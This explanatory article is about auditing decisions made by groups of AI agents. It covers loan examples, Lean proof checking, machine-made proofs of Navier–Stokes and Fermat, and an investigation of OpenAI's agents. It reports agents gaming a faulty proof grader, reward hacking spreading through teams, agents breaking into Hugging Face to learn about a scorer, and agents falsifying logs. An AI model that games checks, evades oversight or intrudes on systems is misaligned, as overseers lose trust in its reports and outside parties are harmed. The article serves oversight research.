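# Auditing the decisions of groups of AI agents when people cannot follow the reasoning

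## How groups of AI agents decide and why people cannot follow them

Auditing the decisions of groups of AI agents means using evidence to establish how several cooperating AI systems reached a joint result and whether they reached it in an acceptable way. It is one branch of human oversight of AI, in which people monitor automated systems and step in when they fail. Auditing these groups is difficult because the agents' exchanges are often too long for anyone to read or in a form that no outsider understands.

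An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. A program that opens a customer's file, finds that a payslip is missing, requests it and recalculates is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question about mortgages is not. A group of agents is several agents that exchange messages or share work and produce a joint result. They may all be copies of a single model, and they may communicate only through a shared folder, so long as one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. Their deliberation is all their reasoning, messages and actions on the way to a decision.

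Such groups have grown fast. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of agents and one researcher had produced it in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, though they started with 47 small results from the first attempt. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) cites about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and about 1,200 agents whose records outside investigators read after many of them had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Davenport guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents.

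Ordinary businesses lag behind these numbers. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents outside software development. But researchers have already built groups of agents that assess credit, trade securities and weigh options in healthcare management, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses of AI. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues argue in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that an overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant facts and fitting intentions. A loan officer who signs off on a group of agents' decision, with no way to find out how they reached it, has authority and good intentions but lacks the relevant facts.

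### How a group arrives at a result

The simplest arrangement puts one agent in charge. In the 1,000-agent Fermat run, a lead agent had the job of splitting 60 mathematical statements into parts and assigning them to 999 helpers, which recorded finished work in a shared database. Agents can also hand tasks directly to one another without a lead agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a failure may then pass through several hand-offs before it is noticed, and that tracing its cause becomes intractable unless every task keeps an identifier as it moves between agents.

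Other groups discuss and then vote, or revise their scores over several rounds until they reach a joint ranking. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of such voting in which groups of four agents chose between two options in hiring, investment or property buying. The facts all four agents knew pointed to the worse option, while the facts that should have decided the matter were held by single agents. Groups running the model Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence that a group has weighed what its members know.

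In a third design, the agents read from and write to a shared board instead of talking to each other directly. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which a critic agent points out errors on the board and a decider agent judges whether the messages are sufficient for an answer. Once they are, the decider gives the answer and the work stops. The first Fermat team instead shared a growing tree of statements, from which any agent could pick an unproved piece.

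Finally, one agent can merge or judge what the others produce. Anthropic set 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings on a forum, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on which flaws were new and valid. *HARP* (2026) simulates a bank in which agents for policy, risk, fraud and compliance pass their outputs to a "decision engine", which must approve or reject each request and attach an explanation. This design is meant to give auditors a single point to inspect, but how much they learn there depends on what the other agents passed along.

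### Five agents and a loan

*MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) divides credit assessment among agents that assemble the applicant's data, agents that examine risk, an agent that makes the case for lending, and later stages that weigh the two sides and decide. The following example is invented and has five agents in roles borrowed from *MASCA*.

A woman asks a bank for a loan that would cost her 400 euros a month. The data agent reads her payslips and posts a profile: she takes home 3,000 euros a month, including 300 in commission, and already pays 600 a month towards other debts. The income agent finds that she changed employers four months ago, leaves out the commission as too uncertain, and reports an income of 2,700. The debt agent adds the new repayment to the existing ones and reports that the total of 1,000 would take 37 per cent of her income, above the bank's limit of 35.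 The reward agent, which argues for the loan, objects that she has not missed a payment in ten years and that the share is only 33 per cent if the commission is included. In a second round, the income agent repeats its figure. The deciding agent then rejects the application, giving as its reason that repayments would exceed 35 per cent of her reliable income.

The bank now holds five transcripts, one for each agent. Each records the instructions the agent received, the files it opened, the calculations it ran, the messages it exchanged, and its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. The decision depended on whether to count 300 euros of commission. Yet the deciding agent's transcript shows only the two competing percentages, and the reasons for leaving the commission out appear only in the income agent's chain of thought. Reid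 and colleagues describe the same problem in real systems, where no single log captures the full chain of reasoning.

A patient reader could still work out what happened from five transcripts, but some groups leave less of a record. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, 27 agents share a chat and carry memory files from one session to the next. The agents condense these files when they grow too long. Kozobarich observed in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that this keeps the conclusions but often loses the doubts and reasoning behind them.

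### Evaluating a decision and auditing it

Auditing a decision means establishing from evidence how the group reached it and whether that process was acceptable. A reviewer at the bank who asks how the agents came to refuse the loan is auditing the decision. The reviewer could also evaluate the decision by judging whether the refusal was right or good, whatever produced it.

A reviewer can audit the loan decision but cannot evaluate whether it was right. The transcripts show that the agents excluded the commission, and the reviewer can check whether the bank's policy allows this after a change of job. But nobody will ever learn whether the woman would have repaid, because she never got the money. The reverse is true of the Fermat proof. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, establishes that the result is right, so a mathematician can rely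 on the theorem without knowing why the agents proved it the way they did. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, counted 29,500 intermediate theorems in the first version, which contained 13 million lines of code.

Evaluation and audit of the same work can also give opposite results. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) reports such a case from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off, which means averaging the speed for each fly and then across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin, and it would have passed if judged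 on the output alone.

When the team checked the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With other flies, the same shortcut could easily produce a wrong number in an equally tidy output file.

### What supervising agents is like

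The laboratory team runs its agents under fixed conditions and reviews their outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching them work. It looks where experience suggests that something may have gone wrong. In a second task, for example, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The lead researcher's first check was a simple plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines do not alternate, an earlier step has gone wrong.

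That check catches gross errors but misses a shift of one video frame. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame. The code runs without an error message and the plot still looks plausible, but each label may now belong to the wrong moment.

The researchers also disagreed about how much to tell an agent beforehand. The project's supervisor warned that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the task, which would make the agent's success partly the researchers' own. Sparse instructions exposed the agent's assumptions, but in one small trial they made its work slightly worse. Choices like these determine how much of the agent's reasoning an overseer will later have to reconstruct.

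Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it does and can control it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop watching it. The laboratory cases come from one setting, where the team had reference answers and the agents' tasks were small enough to retrace. A bank that uses a group of agents and has no reference answers will find their decisions harder to check.

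### Five obstacles to reading a deliberation

Reasoning is legible if a person can read and understand it. Four things can make a deliberation illegible, and a fifth can make a legible one misleading.

The most familiar obstacle is the volume of text that agents produce. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to name the two cities, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. The 1,000-agent Fermat run generated roughly 2 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which would take one person decades to read.

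When agents use a private vocabulary, people can misunderstand them even with unlimited time to read. Agents in the Emergence World experiment, for instance, gave ordinary words private meanings, so an outsider could recognise every word and still misread the sentence. Reid and colleagues see a more general pressure towards less readable reasoning. Current agents reason in human language because their models learned from human text, but further training for performance may favour notations that are more efficient and harder to read.

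Instead of text, one model can send another the numbers it computes with internally. In the loan case, the debt agent would then receive a long string of decimals where a clerk would expect "2,700, commission excluded".

Some reasoning is in plain view but beyond the reader's expertise. The one-frame shift in the fly data is in ordinary code, but a reader who does not know that Python counts from 0 and MATLAB from 1 will miss it.

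The remaining obstacle is unfaithful explanations, which do not report what produced the decision. They can still be short, clear and well argued. If the agents would have granted the same loan to a man, the sentence about reliable income would still read well, but it would leave out the effect of the applicant's gender. Jajoo and colleagues tested for this by changing only the applicant's gender, from male to female, in 115 files. The outcome changed in 14. Some of those changes may be chance, since agents can answer differently when given the same file twice, but accuracy also fell, from 65 to 58 per cent. Someone reading a single file would have had nothing to compare its decision and reasons to.

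Unfaithful text differs from the other obstacles because readers believe they have understood it. Readers facing a million messages, an unknown term, a column of decimals or an advanced proof know they are lost and can ask for more time, a glossary, a translation or an expert. A clear but unfaithful explanation gives them no reason to ask for help, and rereading it only makes them more confident. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made risky choices alongside a partner and also said who was responsible. What they said had little relation to how far they had actually moved towards the partner's position. A group may even hold a view that none of its members explains.

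A more elaborate review does not necessarily help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes a structured way for an AI auditor to compare agents' lines of reasoning, but acknowledges that this structure may make the final answer look more reliable than it is. Decisions therefore have to be checked against evidence outside the agents' explanations. For trading agents, which act continuously and make more decisions than people can read, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes that ordinary software keep the records, replay decisions on identical inputs and compare the agent's books with the broker's. An AI auditor could then draft findings from those records for a human to sign off.

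Researchers disagree about how much weight a chain of thought deserves. Passi and Singh call asking an agent to narrate its reasons a "poor, if not harmful, substitute" for real auditability. Reid and colleagues accept that a chain of thought may not be faithful, but count it among the best tools available because a model uses it as a scratch-pad and on some tasks cannot reach the answer without writing certain things down. Part of the disagreement is about what the term covers. Passi and Singh mean an account the model produces after the work, which cannot have affected the decision, whereas reasoning the model writes beforehand feeds into what it does next. An auditor of the loan would do better to read what the income agent wrote before it sent its figure of 2,700 than to ask it the next day why it left out the commission.

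## Proofs by thousands of agents: checking the result without the reasoning

In mathematics, a person can sometimes know that the agents' result is right without reading any of their deliberation. The largest case so far dates from September 2026, when the AI company OpenAI published a proof by its agents about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether this was possible, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer.

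### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI gives its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Staff launched the agents on 1 September in groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while C and D require a case in which it breaks down. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier, related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group for new prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

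The work on Navier–Stokes alone produced 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them, or nearly four working years. Rerunning the work to watch it would be expensive. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model.

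GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into the language of the proof checker Lean and verifying it. People chose the problems and steered the agents, and machines did all the checking that OpenAI describes. The company does not report that any mathematician read the argument before its release, or that anyone compared the Lean version of the theorem with the institute's wording. Outsiders can do both, because OpenAI released its paper with the Lean proof, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

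### The dispute over where the ideas came from

OpenAI had started work because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had collaborated privately for most of a year on closely related equations. They used several AI models, and Buckmaster says all their drafts went into Codex. He asked OpenAI staff whether the new model had been trained on those sessions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that they told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and is not accusing anyone.

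OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. But it also wrote that it could not rule out the unlikely possibility that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models. A day later, the company told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That statement covers August, when the pair made their main breakthrough, but not the earlier drafts or anyone else's prompts.

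The mathematics gives some support to each side. Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on the problem by applying a smooth outside force to the fluid, an approach few others were pursuing, and OpenAI's proof also uses such a force. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the pair had a specific method for a related one. But OpenAI says it set agents to work on all four versions of the problem, so some were bound to try a force. The Euler results also differ, because only the pair's result involves a force acting on the fluid. This makes outright copying less likely, but it does not rule out that the drafts made the model slightly better at this kind of argument.

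An audit of the agents might not settle the matter. An agent's transcript should show whether it opened a stored draft, and a hint from a researcher might appear in the prompts, which OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge. But if drafts were used in training, they would have changed the model before any agent sent a message, so reading all 2.7 million messages might reveal nothing. To check for that, an auditor would need OpenAI's training records. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* points out that outsiders cannot verify the company's assurances, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats this as a wider problem for anyone who uses an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

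None of this affects whether the theorem is true. Lean would accept the same file whether the agents invented the argument or took it from somebody's draft.

### How a proof checker works

Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language, which gives each symbol an exact meaning. A person or an AI then writes a proof. Helper programs expand it into a complete chain of elementary steps, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. Finally, a small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

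Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. The helper programs can contain errors and the agents can be careless or dishonest, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A fault in the kernel could let a false theorem through, so careful users also check the proof with a second kernel that other people wrote independently.

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. One of them lets a proof pick a member from any collection that isn't empty. People can add more, and someone who added Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean will print the list of axioms behind any theorem, but a person has to read it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to accept a bogus proof a few lines long. An extra axiom in the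 printed list revealed that the proof was bogus.

A dishonest proof could also interfere with how Lean reads the theorem. Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator to guard against this. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the same statement and uses only permitted axioms. The developers recommend comparator for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, and their Lean manual also lists "unaligned AI" as a high-risk case.

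### A theorem that proves less than it seems to

The kernel cannot tell whether a theorem means what its readers think. Suppose that a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and an agent delivers this:

`theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) : 0 ≤ balance - withdrawal`

In words, for any balance and any withdrawal, the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero. Lean accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. But `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Lean defines 3 minus 5 as 0. The theorem therefore holds even when a customer with 3 euros withdraws 5. The proof relies only on the fact that a natural number is never less than zero, so it does not show that the bank prevents overdrafts.

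Replacing `Nat` with `Int`, the integers, exposes the problem. Now 3 minus 5 is −2, so the statement is false and Lean rejects every attempt to prove it. To get a true theorem, the agent must add the condition that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance. The bank can then ask its original question, whether its software enforces that condition.

OpenAI's theorem needs the same kind of reading. It concerns a fluid at rest that a smooth outside force sets in motion. That is enough for versions C and D of the prize problem, which allow such a force. The theorem does not settle whether a fluid can break down without one, though someone who has heard only that "Navier–Stokes blows up" might well think it does. Anyone checking the Lean file would also have to read the definitions of smoothness, energy and a solution to the equations, because an odd convention in any of them could weaken the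 theorem, as `Nat` weakened the one about the bank.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

For Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote the goal and the agents wrote everything else. The goal is a single line, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Almost anyone can judge whether this is the right statement because it uses only addition and powers. How much a person must read depends on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

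Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company checked the proof. The agents' shared platform compiled each piece separately and treated the pieces it depended on as correct. So when the last piece was proved, one agent told its readers to call the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform. A day later it built them as one project, with the build set to fail if the proof had any gap or used anything beyond the three standard axioms. A tool called Comparator then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, written by other programmers in a different language, also accepted the proof.

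People took much longer to check a proof of the same theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and two months into an intensive review, a question from one reviewer exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. Some proofs are even harder to check in full. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, is spread across several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that translating proofs into Lean automatically would help to eliminate errors in existing mathematics and reduce referees' workload.

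The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one). Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Such mistakes waste time but cannot invalidate the result when the proof checker is sound, because Lean would have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

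It is harder to learn how the agents found the proof. Anthropic published the code without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. It did release excerpts of their reasoning, but Claude, the model behind the agents, chose most of them, and the company did not verify the mathematics in them. Claude itself described the proof as "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. Several theorems named after mathematicians such as Ribet and Mazur are restricted versions that cover only what this proof needed. A reader going by the names alone could easily mistake them for the general theorems, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as such.

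### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) summarises a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents also submitted formal proofs to an automatic check, with a very different outcome. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, some easy and some unsolved. They told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt to bypass the check would earn no credit. Agents could post on a message board, write to one another privately and read every successful submission in a shared library.

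In the first 57 minutes the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader and got a worthless proof accepted by tampering with notation. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's author did not intend.

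By Clark's account, 9 per cent of the agents used the flaw readily and another 5 per cent joined in after hesitating. These 14 agents were responsible for nearly half of the group's reported results. Another 24 per cent refused and protested, and the other 62 per cent never noticed, because the problems disappeared so quickly. Some of those who gave in had watched false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others had lost problems to cheating agents while working on them honestly.

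The protesting agents sent bug reports and proposed repairs, but the researchers weren't monitoring that channel during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof themselves. One agent complained on the public board that the others had solved everything with notation tricks. Anyone reading the board would have seen the complaint, but the problem didn't show in the final score, which was a perfect 71 out of 71.

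The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the work as a case study rather than a benchmark. The percentages come from one run with one model, so they are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in general. But the episode shows how a formal check can fail even when nobody has broken its logic. Comparator is meant to catch proofs that change how Lean interprets a theorem, by checking them against a statement the agents cannot edit.

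### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of contagion in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, for instance by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer, although the instructions forbade this.

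When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94 per cent cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning as grounds for copying, but Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed the "accepted" label, because written reasoning may not reflect an agent's actual reasons.

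Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test. Warnings worked better if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

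The effect also reached agents with no direct contact with the source. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and put one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the 94 per cent figure can't be applied to agents that assess loans or plan treatments. It is still good evidence that how a model behaves when working alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

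### What agreement between agents is worth

Agreement among several agents makes a shared mistake unlikely only if they worked separately, but people often treat it as a substitute for checking. Suppose five agents submit code that passes the same test, and each would cheat 7 per cent of the time on its own. If they work independently, the chance that all five cheated is 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000.

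Now suppose the others see the first agent's work, marked as accepted, before they start, and each copies an accepted cheat 94 per cent of the time. The chance that all five cheated becomes 0.07 × 0.94⁴, or about one in 18. The calculation is rough, and one in 600,000 is itself too optimistic, because copies of one model can share a weakness. But someone who sees only the results cannot tell the two groups apart, because all five agents passed in both.

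Comparing the submissions may not help either. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. An auditor needs a log of what each agent read and when, to know what it had seen before it answered. It also helps to give the problem to a few agents with no access to the shared record. If they reach the same answer, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among agents that had access.

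Silence from agents is weak evidence of consent. In the DeepMind case, sixty-two agents raised no objection to the false proofs because they did not know about them. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the work is accepted.

### Which decisions have a check like this

Lean works because somebody can write down in advance exactly what counts as a right answer. This is possible for theorems and for some software. For example, a programmer can state that a sorting routine must return the same items in increasing order, and ask for a proof that it does. Other answers are hard to find but easy to test, such as a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Ordinary software tests are less reliable, because they cover only the cases the programmer thought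 of and can be wrong.

Most decisions people would like to hand to groups of agents have no such check. A government that raises a tax can't see what would have happened without the rise, and its citizens may disagree about which outcome was better. A trial can establish that a drug helps most patients, but a doctor never learns how a particular patient would have done on another drug. A company's strategy may be the best choice at the time and still fail because a competitor reacts to it. For questions like these, researchers have proposed substitutes such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge.

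A checker can still verify parts of such decisions. In the loan example, a program can confirm that the repayments exceed the bank's limit when the commission is left out, but it cannot determine whether the bank should have counted the commission.

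## The Hugging Face investigation: reading 1,200 agents with the help of other agents

People have to work from the records agents leave behind when no formal check exists. Three outside researchers tried this in the summer of 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

The break-in grew out of a test in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 ended up exchanging messages through a software store they all used. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden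 strings, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such check. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find information about the scorer.

### Three people, six days and seven questions

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they could establish in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

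They had agreed seven questions with the company beforehand: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI asked for the last one. These are all questions for an audit rather than an evaluation, because the attack was obviously wrong but it was far from clear how hundreds of agents had come to take part in it.

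The researchers had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they received more evidence each time. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

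Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged only two million each, the full set would contain 2.6 billion, more than the 1,000 agents in the Fermat run produced. OpenAI gave the researchers free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and by the third visit let them run 400 million tokens a minute through it, enough to process 2.6 billion in under seven minutes. The researchers estimate that their usage was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

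### Agents that read other agents' records

The researchers gave most of the reading to analysis agents, which are AI agents that investigators use to read and report on other agents' records. An analysis agent often managed a large tree of sub-agents, which read parts of the records and reported back to it.

For example, to find out whether any agent tried to warn a human, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in sections, because a transcript of several million tokens is too long for a model to take in at once. The model listed any entries in which an agent seemed to consider a warning, explained the context, and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, sometimes sent a sub-agent to read a whole transcript, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers inspected some of the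 passages themselves. The search produced ten hits. Some were false alarms, which left between three and six agents that had briefly considered alerting somebody but didn't do so.

The researchers ran twelve such searches over the full set, on topics including the attack itself, deception of humans and help given to other agents. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches, including those on large joint projects and on how the agents organised their teams.

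A search like this finds passages, but it doesn't show how one agent influenced another. To trace that influence, the researchers matched a message on the board to the point in a transcript where an agent had written it and the points in other transcripts where agents had read it. This let them follow the reasoning of both the writer and the readers. Many messages are close to meaningless without this context. The first one on the board asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer". Its author's transcript makes clear that the program throws away whatever the faulty part produces, so an attacker can't use the bug. Tracing also showed that, of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with a single coordinating agent.

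To work out which agent passed an idea to another, an auditor also has to know which one had it first. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. So the researchers looked for steps where an agent happened to see the time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the steps in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140, this method would place step 110 at 10:05.

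They tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. In about 139,000 trials, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The trials overstate the method's accuracy because known times come in clusters, so a hidden one tends to have close neighbours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes.

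### What a sample of 100 messages can show

Auditors who get their records from the company they are auditing need a way to find out what is missing. Here they could check the transcripts against the message board. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should have been written by an agent whose transcript was included.

On their second visit the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, and 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis agent could trace only 3 of the 15 to a transcript in the set. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them.

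The usual measure of uncertainty for such a share is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of messages. The true share will normally lie within two standard errors of p. For 3 out of 15 messages, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/15), or about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be between almost zero and 40 per cent. For 25 per cent of 300 messages, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the range is 20 to 30 per cent.

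Chance in the sampling can't explain the difference between 3 and 6, because both searches concerned the same 15 messages. The first search missed half the authors that the second one found. A larger sample would have narrowed the range without correcting that mistake, because the same search would have kept missing authors at the same rate.

Even so, the test had shown that most of the relevant transcripts were probably missing. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple rule: every ExploitGym run by the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, that mentioned the board's address. Some of these were already in the first set. The researchers drew another 100 messages, and this time told the analysis agent to search exhaustively and try again when it failed. It found the exact action that had written 93 of them. For six more it found the probable author but not the action,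 often because part of the transcript was missing. One message remained without an author. (The report's detailed breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 per cent of it. The arithmetic broadly supports them. With one author missing out of 100, the best guess for the first figure is 99 per cent. Suppose the truth were only 95 per cent. Then the chance of drawing at most one message by an outside agent would be

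0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 per cent. If the truth were 90 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 3,000. So "over 95 per cent" is a reasonable conclusion from this sample, though "well over" is slightly generous. For the second figure, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07/100), or about 2.6 points, and the true share probably lies between 88 and 98 per cent.

These sums come out almost the same whether the board holds 7,000 messages or 70,000, which makes sampling attractive for very large records. But sampling works badly for rare events. If one message in a thousand revealed some especially harmful plan, 70,000 messages would include about 70 of them, yet a random sample of 100 would contain none nine times out of ten, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.9. Somebody would have to read about 3,000 messages to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A bank that leaves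 its loan decisions to agents faces the same problem. If it reviews 100 refusals at random, it will almost certainly notice an error that affects one refusal in ten, but it will probably miss one that affects one in a thousand.

The test also cannot detect agents that communicated only outside the main board, because it starts from that board. OpenAI estimates that the board holds at least 95 per cent of what the agents exchanged through the shared software store, but the researchers saw signs that some agents had also passed files through outside services. Some of the available records were inaccurate too, because agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

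### Errors in the analysis

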